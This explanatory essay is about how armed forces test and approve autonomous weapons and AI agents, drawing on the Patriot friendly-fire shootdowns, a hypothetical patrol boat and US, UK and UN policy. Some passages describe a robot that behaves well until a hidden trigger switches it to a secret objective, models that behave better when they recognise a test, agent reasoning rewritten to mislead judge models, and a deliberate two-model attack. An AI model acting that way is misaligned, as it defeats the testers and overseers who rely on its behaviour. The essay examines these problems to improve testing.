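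The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. As it began to descend, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The system sent an electronic "friend or foe" request and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out what an RAF inquiry found. Much of what went wrong had looked acceptable on its own:

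| What went wrong | Why it had looked acceptable |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's identification equipment did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display | Ground crew had checked the equipment before the flight, and the navigator had checked the switches |
| The battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft used | Its equipment for encrypted identification was working |
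| The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the US | It could reach headquarters by radio through a nearby battery |
| The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad | They covered the many types available worldwide |
| The crew's training had not focused on false alarms | The crew were fully trained and followed the rules |
| The route home did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were | The Tornado kept to the published speeds and heights |

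*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command put more emphasis on the Tornado's failure to reply. A reply would have prevented the engagement, but the RAF inquiry concluded that waiting to fire would probably have prevented it too, because the computer would have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

Testers could have checked every item in the table separately without discovering what would happen when they coincided. They could also have badly underestimated how often they would coincide. Suppose a battery lacks its communications equipment on one day in 20 and lacks the codes equally often. If the two problems are independent, they coincide on one day in 400. But the RAF inquiry thought the poor connections might have made it harder to obtain the codes. If the codes are missing only when the equipment is, they coincide on one day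 in 20.

In April 2003, operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook a U.S. Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Agreement between three sites is strong confirmation only if they don't tend to make the same mistake at the same time.

The two shootdowns give very different error rates per flight and per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot crews shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. By the clean-run rule, showing that the rate was below 1 in 20,000 would have taken about 60,000 flights without a shootdown, more than were flown in the whole campaign. But US Patriot units made only 11 engagements, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, so 18% of the engagements were against friendly aircraft.

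The Defense Science Board criticised Patriot's way of operating as poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. The process was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software. That would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. A simulated mass missile raid would have tested Patriot's speed severely, but the system would have passed by firing quickly, which proved fatal among so many friendly aircraft. A tester might have considered the conditions that were dangerous for the Tornado easy.

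More testing would not have helped with one of the weaknesses, because it was already known. The encrypted identification system had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

### Knowing what a machine will do, and why

Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that a record of reliable behaviour, though enough for trust in ordinary equipment, is not enough for trust in an autonomous weapon. In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, Danks (2016) gives the example of trusting a computer because you know how it will function, including when it will break down, even if you don't know why.

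Soldiers need a different kind of trust in each other. Battles change quickly and training can't cover every situation, so soldiers also rely on knowing what their comrades believe, value and are trying to do. They need similar knowledge about an autonomous weapon that adapts to changing conditions, because it may do something new even in a familiar situation, but they usually don't understand its reasons. In the slides for a related talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks conclude that, at least for near-future weapons, more autonomy paradoxically means less trust.

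Any test record, however long, fits many different rules that the machine could be following, and these rules would produce different behaviour in untested situations. Testers who plan to trust the machine only in situations similar to the tested ones still need to know which features it responds to, because they can't judge similarity without knowing that. For example, two stretches of calm sea that look identical to a sailor may look very different to a camera system that struggles with glare.

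This is a strong reason to understand the machine, but the understanding doesn't have to be psychological. Engineers can trust a bridge in a storm it has never been through because they know how steel behaves under load. Roff and Danks note that the "why" of an ordinary weapon is purely mechanistic. If the patrol boat steers by hand-written rules, engineers can read them. A large neural network is much harder to understand in this way, so the argument applies more strongly to it.

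People still send each other into danger even though they can also misjudge a comrade's reasons. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unreliability should affect how, when and where armed forces use such weapons, but that it doesn't justify a blanket conclusion about them. Roff and Danks don't rule out autonomous weapons either. They suggest giving each weapon a specialist handler, as military dogs have, training it alongside the unit that will use it, and changing how armed forces develop and buy it so that everyone involved understands it.

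A handler who watched a machine for a year would see more of its behaviour, which could help with familiar situations, but would still have only a record of what it did. A dog handler can also draw on what dogs have in common, whereas a new AI model may have little in common with the last one.

### Testing for the reason

Edge tests can provide evidence about reasons if testers choose them to separate one reason from another. Suppose the patrol boat slows down in every run with 28 minutes of jamming, as it should. It may do so because its instruments disagree about where it is, or because a timer shows 20 minutes without a satellite signal. The two rules predict different behaviour elsewhere:

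| Situation | Boat that compares its instruments | Boat that uses a timer |
|---|---|---|
| 28 minutes of jamming | Slows | Slows |
| 10 minutes of jamming in a strong current | Usually slows | Usually keeps its speed |
| False satellite signals | Usually slows | Keeps its speed |

Repeating the 28-minute run would never distinguish a boat that compares its instruments from one that uses a timer. A ten-minute run in a strong current is less extreme but much more useful. If a boat that compares its instruments slows down in 95% of such runs and a boat with a timer does so in 5%, then slowing down has a likelihood ratio of 19. Someone who began with even odds and saw the boat slow down should become 95% confident that it compares its instruments. They should therefore also be more confident that it will cope with false signals, even if nobody has tested how it responds to them.

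Like the earlier comparisons, this test considers only two kinds of boat, and the actual boat may be neither. For example, a developer could have added a rule to slow down in strong currents. A boat with that rule and a timer would do well in this test but still follow false signals.

Testers can learn more from each run by recording the software's internal decisions. They can then check the log to see whether the timer triggered the slowdown, instead of guessing. They can also replay the recorded data with the timer changed from 28 minutes to 5 and everything else the same. If the boat no longer slows down, the timer caused the slowdown in that situation.

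*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar methods for AI agents, which are programs that work towards a goal in many steps and choose their own tools and sources of information. Testers can log which memories and tools an agent used, replay a run with recorded responses in place of live ones, or alter the agent's memory and see whether its behaviour changes. Logs alone can't show which item caused a change in behaviour, and a replay reproduces only what the testers recorded.

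An agent's written explanation of its reasoning is a less direct record because it may not match what produced the action. It can also mislead whoever checks it. Richard and colleagues cite a study of AI models that judge other agents' work. When researchers rewrote an agent's reasoning but left its actions unchanged, the judges' false-positive rates rose by as much as 90%. A record of the values that triggered the patrol boat's turn would therefore be better evidence than a fluent account of why it turned.

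### A machine that passes every test

Devitt imagines malevolent programmers who build a robot to behave well for years. It passes hundreds of real tests and thousands of simulated ones. It then switches to a secret objective on a date its makers chose in advance.

The example builds on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every green emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". Likewise, every test passed before the switch fits both an honest machine and a treacherous one.

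Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio between the two machines is exactly 1. Suppose the testers think there is a 90% chance that the patrol boat is sound, a 9% chance that it has the navigation fault, and a 1% chance that it will switch. Ten passes at the edge would almost rule out the navigation fault. The chance of a switch would rise to 1.1%, and a million further passes would not change it.

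Testers can look for some triggers directly, for example by setting the boat's clock forward to find one that depends on the date. But Devitt also considers a switch that someone activates remotely. If a secret message of just 64 bits activates it, there are about 18 quintillion possible messages, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. Engineers would do better to inspect the code, control who can alter it and block unauthorised messages, all of which provide evidence about the boat without relying on watching it perform.

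A similar fault can occur by accident. A 32-bit counter that counts milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days. If the boat's software handles the overflow badly and testers restart the software every week, the boat could pass every test and then fail on its first long deployment. Testers can find this fault by leaving the boat running for two months, but only if somebody thinks to test continuous running time.

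Developers have reported that some language models show signs of recognising evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will be better than its performance in service. Suppose a system would fail 10% of real missions, but it recognises 90% of tests and never fails those. If it fails 10% of the remaining tests, it will fail only 1% of tests overall. This could matter for military systems built on language models, although recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. The problem doesn't arise for a boat that steers by simple written rules. Testers of systems built on language models can try to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work, and compare the results with behaviour in service.

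### AI agents in headquarters

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. It promised rigorous testing. The study by Richard and colleagues, published in August 2026, asks how much confidence such testing can justify. They screened 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 testing and evaluation practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions, and that AI agents weaken all of them:

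| What testers assume | How an AI agent could undermine it |
|---|---|
| They can sort the system's behaviour into classes and test examples of each | Two transfers of a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack without protection |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | An ally's system joins after testing, with its own rules |
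| Repeated trials come from a stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
| Evidence stays current until someone declares a change | The agent carries its own inferences from one watch to the next |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities, perhaps because it misunderstood the commander |
| Tests of components are a guide to the whole | Separate agents produce sound plans for supplies and strikes that assume different timetables |
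| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can check them |

This affects boundary testing because testers can look for a boundary only if they have some idea of the range of possible inputs. The patrol boat's testers could vary sea state and jamming. But when an agent chooses its own sources, its inputs depend partly on its earlier choices. If a tester changes the scenario, what the agent reads may change too, and the tester then can't easily tell which change affected the result.

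The study gives good reasons to doubt broad claims, but it does not measure how often tests of military agents give misleading results. Richard and colleagues inferred most of the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, and classified programmes may already have dealt with some of them. However, one experiment they cite shows that the problem with components can be large. A malicious user who combined two apparently safe models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% when attacking either model alone. The attack was deliberate, so the 43% figure does not estimate how often unsafe outputs would occur in a military headquarters.

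Richard and colleagues conclude that several narrower claims are still possible if the methods for supporting them mature. Testers could claim that an agent is suitable for one stated role, such as proposing how to redistribute supplies within a region, rather than reliable in command generally. They could also judge the whole sequence of steps, because an acceptable plan may have depended on an invented report or a search the agent had no permission to make.

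Armed forces could enforce some limits with software that checks each action before it happens, much as runtime assurance does for an aircraft. For example, the software could require an officer's approval to transfer any unit that is protecting an imminent attack. This works for rules that engineers can state precisely, but an instruction such as "follow the commander's intent" is much harder to turn into a check.

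Testers could also measure how much an agent's results vary when they repeat a task with the same software, tools and starting memory. Small errors can add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get all the steps of a 50-step task right 61% of the time, assuming that errors are independent and that it never corrects them. In practice, one error can make the next more likely, or the agent may notice and correct it, so testers need to measure complete tasks.

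### Narrower claims and unfamiliar conditions

Owners can avoid some extrapolation by limiting their claims to conditions they have tested. The patrol boat's owners might claim only that it works up to sea state 4 with 15 minutes of jamming, where they have plenty of results. Makers of driverless cars set similar limits on weather, road type and speed. Richard and colleagues warn that military operations are harder to describe in advance, and an enemy has reason to push the boat outside any limits its owners choose.

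The claim is also of little use if nobody notices when the boat leaves the envelope. In an interview with Increment, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks argues that AI systems can be highly reliable in particular contexts but are not necessarily good at recognising which context they are in. Danks wants a person to examine the system and its situation before each mission and decide whether to go ahead. This check would keep the boat in port on a stormy day, but the officer might not be able to call it back if conditions changed after it left.

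Engineers can add software that detects unfamiliar conditions and makes the boat fall back. A simple version raises an alarm when any reading is in the most unusual 1% of its normal range. With ten independent readings, it would raise an alarm on almost 10% of ordinary patrols. It would still miss false satellite signals if every reading looked normal. Comparing the satellite position with radar and motion sensors would be a better check, because the readings might disagree even when each one looks plausible.

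The Tornado accident shows what can happen when a fault goes unnoticed. Procedures already existed for aircraft with failed identification equipment, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure. After the accident, the Ministry of Defence accepted recommendations to make the cockpit warning cover every kind of failure and to check each aircraft's identification equipment after take-off.

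Testers can estimate how well a detector works by keeping some unusual conditions secret from its developers. If the detector flags most of them as unfamiliar, it will probably flag some others too. But as with planted faults, the secret conditions may be easier to detect than ones nobody imagined.

### Evidence with an expiry date

Armed forces can also state when a test result expires. The patrol boat's owners might decide that its rough-water results expire after a change to the navigation software, after a year, or when intelligence officers discover a new kind of jammer. Richard and colleagues recommend defining such conditions in advance and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They also suggest borrowing from medical regulation, where a manufacturer can get advance approval for a limited range of later changes. This could reduce the burden on a navy that updates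 its software every month.

Expiry rules based on software versions can miss gradual changes in a system that learns or remembers. One remedy is to keep a copy of the system as it was when it passed its tests, and regularly give the copy and the system in service the same inputs. If the two begin to make different decisions, the old evidence may no longer apply. The comparison doesn't show which decision is better. For a boat, the comparison works best one decision at a time, because two boats that steer differently soon face different situations.

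Monitoring failures in service reveals changes more slowly. Suppose a change raises the patrol boat's failure rate from 1% of patrols to 2%. The owners review 300 patrols at a time and raise an alarm if at least seven fail. They would notice the doubling in only about 39% of reviews, and would raise a false alarm in about 3% of reviews if the rate had not changed. Measurements such as how close the boat came to other vessels can reveal a change sooner. Richard and colleagues add that alarms which continually adjust to recent behaviour can miss slow deterioration, so testers also need a fixed standard for comparison.

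British military policy already requires continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their use, according to *Principles into Practice*. This has one advantage over even a well-designed test campaign, which is that real service includes conditions nobody thought to list. A formula from the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing gives a rough estimate of how many such surprises remain:

chance of a new kind of surprise ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of patrols)

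If eight kinds of surprise have each occurred exactly once in 1,000 patrols, the chance that the next patrol will bring a new kind is about 0.8%. The estimate doesn't show how the boat would react, but it can help a navy that is fielding its boats in stages decide when to send more or move to busier waters.

The formula assumes the next patrol is like the earlier ones. At the start of a war, an enemy may introduce several new kinds of surprise in a single week. A navy that needs all its boats on the first day has to field them in stages during peacetime, when the conditions it most needs to learn about may not occur.

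## Who decides that the evidence is enough?

A navy that deploys its boats before testing is finished accepts a risk. Even if testing were complete, someone in authority would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. If tests showed that the patrol boat fails on fewer than 2% of patrols, that person would still have to judge whether the rate is low enough, given the harm the failures would do and the consequences of keeping the boat in port.

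### The same evidence, different decisions

Suppose the boat has passed one edge run, so the testers are 75% confident that it is sound. Three more months of testing would settle the question, and until then sailors would have to continue the patrols in crewed boats. Assume that a boat with the navigation fault would cause four more deaths in those three months than a sound one. The expected number of extra deaths from using the boat now is then 0.25 × 4 = 1. The navy has to compare this with the number of sailors the boat would save by replacing crewed patrols:

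| Situation | Expected extra deaths from using the boat now | Expected deaths of sailors it prevents | Choice with fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 1 | 0.1 | Wait |
| War, no jamming | 1 | 3 | Use the boat |
| War, with jamming in rough seas on half of patrols | 15 | 3 | Wait |
| The same war, but the boat stays in port for those patrols | 0.5 | 1.5 | Use the boat |

The test evidence is the same in every row. War makes crewed patrols more dangerous, which favours using the boat early. But if the enemy jams half of all patrols in rough seas, the gap in failure rate between a flawed boat and a sound one grows about fifteenfold, and so do the expected extra deaths. Keeping the boat in port on the worst days avoids most of that harm and still saves some sailors, so restricted approval can be better than either full approval or refusal.

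These numbers are invented, and real ones would be partly guesswork. The table also gives all deaths equal weight, which the authority may not want to do. Crewed patrols endanger sailors, while a drone boat that has lost its position might hit a ferry full of civilians.

### What the US rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires realistic tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must also look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which can arise when parts that work well separately interact. These requirements apply regardless of how the department buys the weapon.

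Testing an armed patrol boat only in calm water with a clear satellite signal would therefore not be enough. But the directive does not set a number of tests or a maximum failure rate. It tells officials to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", without specifying what level is acceptable.

The 2012 version required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. Scharre (2023), an analyst at CNAS, called "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work. But it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

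Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before armed forces use it. They must check, among other things, that testers assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. The head of the Pentagon's operational test office is not one of them, although the office has a seat on the working group that advises them. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, its environment or the countermeasures it is likely to face change substantially. Commanders must also use each weapon in ways consistent with its testing.

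The directive exempts some systems from the senior review and doesn't cover others at all. It doesn't apply to the patrol boat while the boat is unarmed, even though the boat could sink a yacht in a collision. If the owners added a gun that could choose its own targets, the testing rules would apply. But the gun would not need the senior review if an operator supervised it and it fired only at objects, such as drones, to defend the boat. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks. It would probably cover a Patriot battery, the kind of system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The battery could then avoid the senior review, but it would still have to be tested.

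In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. Testing is still required, but senior officials no longer check whether the tests were good enough. A provision summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and its expected duration. Outsiders learn little about individual reviews. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

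The directive may soon change. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told senators that its policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", Military Times reported. He cited new capabilities, the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, and expected the policy to change more often. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The 90 days ended in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

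The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but it also requires AI systems to be robust, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Taken literally, this calls for tests both inside and outside those conditions. The memorandum also ordered officials to draw up standard methods for testing national-security AI.

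Some members of Congress worry that the update will weaken the rules. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports similar concerns among congressional Democrats. A Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would put design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons into law, so that a defence secretary could not change them alone.

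### Britain, legal review and the UN talks

The UK's rules for military AI, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, require "appropriate human oversight" in their November 2024 version, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. British defence organisations have Responsible AI Senior Officers, so a named person answers for how each organisation applies the rules. The word "appropriate", which the US directive also uses, leaves that person much to decide.

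Countries also have to check whether new weapons are legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The UK is a party, and although the US is not, its Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a full one before a weapon enters service.

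Lawyers need test results for these reviews because the laws of war prohibit weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military target. A weapon might distinguish a warship from a trawler in clear weather but not in fog, so it might be lawful to use only in clear weather. Edge tests can show how thick the fog must be before the weapon can no longer tell them apart. But Article 36 does not prescribe any tests or require countries to publish their reviews, so two countries could review the same weapon using very different evidence.

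UN talks have not yet produced a common standard for what autonomous weapons must pass. In 2019 the countries in the talks agreed on non-binding principles, one of which calls for risk assessment during design, development, testing and deployment. The five-day review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but that the US, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments and the talks require consensus.

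The International Committee of the Red Cross wants the instrument to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a ban would need a test of predictability, and the patrol boat shows why that test would be hard to write. The flawed boat is fairly predictable in calm water but much less so after 20 minutes of jamming in rough seas. Negotiators would have to decide which conditions count and how often a weapon may do something its operators did not expect.

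### Who does the checking

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to assess new weapons independently of the organisations that develop and buy them. The services run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes and judges the results. Directive 3000.09 also requires it to set standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and for data collection after they enter service.

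In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work, and he expected the cut to save about $300 million a year. Some of the work may have been redundant, so the cut doesn't prove that tests have become worse. But the demand for checking is likely to rise. The Pentagon asked for $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group in fiscal 2027, more than 240 times the group's budget the year before.

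Other oversight is also limited. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously afterwards. The division that helps staff apply the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters because continuous monitoring would reveal when old test results no longer apply.

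Hegseth is giving more of the work to people who want to use autonomous systems quickly. On 30 September 2026 he announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command. According to MeriTalk, its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote to industry in October that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut". They also promised not to declare systems ready "on paper". The letter didn't give a start date for operational testing.

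According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one joint task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar new command its own authority over operational tests. Combining these jobs could make tests more realistic, because the testers would know the mission and could change a scenario within days. But people whose success depends on getting drones into service have a reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably, which is why Congress made the older test office independent.

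The final arrangement is uncertain. Support for the command in the annual defence bill looked weak in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that West and Strasiser said in a memo that the defence secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't act.

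Even with honest judges, a competition can overstate how well the winner works. Suppose 20 companies enter drones that all succeed on 70% of missions, and each drone flies ten missions. There is a 96% chance that at least one will succeed nine or ten times. The army would then buy a drone that appears to work at least 90% of the time but really works 70% of the time. Judges can still use a competition to choose a winner, but they need new runs to estimate how well it works.

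### Is combat the best test?

Hegseth argues that war is changing faster than the Pentagon's process for buying weapons, and he plans to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). His argument is strong. If an enemy changes its jamming every three months and a test campaign takes six, the tests will cover jamming that the enemy no longer uses. Soldiers may also die for lack of a machine that already works. And slow testing doesn't guarantee that armed forces will wait for the results. Manufacturers had built more than 900 F-35s by the time the aircraft's simulator trials ended.

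Combat also supplies things that tests can only imitate, including an enemy who is trying to win. Four companies had contracts under the drone project that held the 2025 jamming trial in Alaska. The two Ukrainian companies did not attend because they were flying their drones in operations at home, according to Defense News, which sent a reporter to the trial. A record of flights through Russian jamming is probably better evidence about such jamming than a four-day trial in Alaska. Trent Emeneker, who leads several of the Pentagon's autonomy projects, said at the trial that the US was far behind and had to catch up.

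The Pentagon has already changed some of its rules to account for the risks of delay. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed in September 2026. Under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using the weapon. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to grant interim approval while they finish the paperwork. Lawyers should complete their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and anyone who refuses a request has to sign an explanation.

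This corrects a familiar bias towards delay, because an official who approves a bad weapon may get the blame while nobody notices the harm done by waiting. But it can create a bias towards approval if refusing takes more work than approving. The memo also tells officials to reuse test results from other parts of government for commanders who face the same threat. That saves time, but the same drone can pose different problems over a desert base and beside a busy airport. The department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says the memo does not authorise compromising the safety of the public or service members.

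The first objection to relying on combat is that it may expose a fault quickly, but only after people have been hurt. If the enemy jams the patrol boat in rough seas on half of its patrols, a flawed boat fails on 36.5% of them. Five combat patrols would then give a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure. Two staged runs under boundary conditions would give a 91% chance, with the other vessels simulated and nobody at risk. If the navy sent 50 boats with the same faulty software into combat, it could expect about 18 failures on the first patrol.

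Combat records also have important gaps. Suppose 20 of 100 boats are lost along with their logs, ten to enemy fire and ten because they lost their position and hit rocks. The boat's own failure rate is 10%, but analysts could estimate anything from 0% to 20%, depending on how many of the losses they attribute to the enemy. Harm to other people can be even harder to count, because a boat may swamp a fishing vessel at night and return with no record of it in its log.

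Commanders also choose when to use a machine. If they keep the boat in port during storms, a hundred successful patrols provide no evidence of how it performs in them. Success in one place also may not carry over to another. The Bolt-M's overheating in the Mojave would matter little to a unit in the Arctic, where the cold might cause problems that no desert trial could reveal. Project Agincourt's leaders partly accept this, since they want commanders in the Pacific and Europe to choose different mixes of machines.

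Combat evidence is therefore useful for finding faults that nobody thought to test for and for deciding which machines to buy in larger numbers, but it is a poor first test for a fault that two staged runs would probably expose. West and Strasiser also told industry that "Urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*. Precision would mean counting every launch, sending logs ashore during the mission, and deciding beforehand what counts as a failure.

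### An assurance case for the patrol boat

Suppose engineers have repaired the boat's navigation fault, carried out new tests and written a new assurance case. The owners no longer claim that it can handle sea state 5 with 30 minutes of jamming. Their main claim is now that the boat is fit for unarmed patrols in one strait, up to sea state 4 and with up to 15 minutes of jamming. They break this into five smaller claims, where a failure still means coming within 50 metres of another vessel:

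| Claim | Evidence | Gap | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails on fewer than 2% of ordinary patrols | 400 live patrols, 3 failures | All between May and September | No patrols when ice could form |
| It fails on fewer than 10% of patrols at sea state 4 with 15 minutes of jamming | 30 live runs, no failures; 2,000 simulated runs, 80 failures | Nobody has validated the simulator for rougher seas | Stay in port above sea state 4 |
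| It slows down and calls an operator if jamming lasts longer than 15 minutes | 40 live runs, all correct | It could still miss up to 7% of cases | No patrols where long jamming is likely |
| It notices false satellite signals | 5,000 simulated runs, 97% detected | No live runs, and the enemy's signals are a guess | Stay within range of a shore radar that can check its position |
| The duty officer answers a call within two minutes | 20 surprise calls, 18 answered in time | Officers could miss up to 28% of calls | The boat stops if nobody answers |

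Before the live trials, the testers ran a boundary search in simulation to check for sudden drops in performance inside the new limits and to decide where to send the real boat. The simulated boat then failed 4% of its runs at the edge of those limits, in sea state 4 with 15 minutes of jamming. None of the 30 live runs there failed, which is consistent with that figure but also, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 9.5%. The owners therefore claim only that "fewer than 10%" of runs would fail, because the 4% figure depends on a simulator that 30 runs can't fully check.

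A commander can combine the first two claims to estimate the risk of a particular operation. In peacetime, when the edge situation arises on one patrol in a thousand, the upper limit on the failure rate stays just under 2%. If the enemy creates that situation on half of all patrols, it rises to

0.5 × 1.9% + 0.5 × 9.5% = 5.7%

Each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, so they hold together with at least 90%.

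The evidence about false signals is much weaker. The detection rate of 97% in 5,000 runs describes only signals that the engineers invented, so the owners don't use it to justify patrols out of radar range. The shore radar measures the boat's position without using the satellite signal, so a false signal is less likely to make both measurements wrong.

Critics should still look for defeaters. Perhaps all 30 live runs had waves from the same direction, or the duty officers had heard that surprise calls were coming. If so, the owners need either new runs or tighter restrictions. They can also use the restrictions to decide which runs are worth paying for. If the sea is above state 4 on a third of winter days, validating the simulator in rougher water could allow the navy many more patrols, while testing in ice might add only a few.

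Even with this case, the navy must decide whether to accept a 5.7% risk of failure. An admiral might reject it in a strait full of ferries but accept it where the only alternative is to send sailors through a minefield. The admiral might even order the boat out at sea state 5, which could be right in an emergency. The approval should then record that no live evidence supports using the boat in those conditions, and name the person who accepted the risk.
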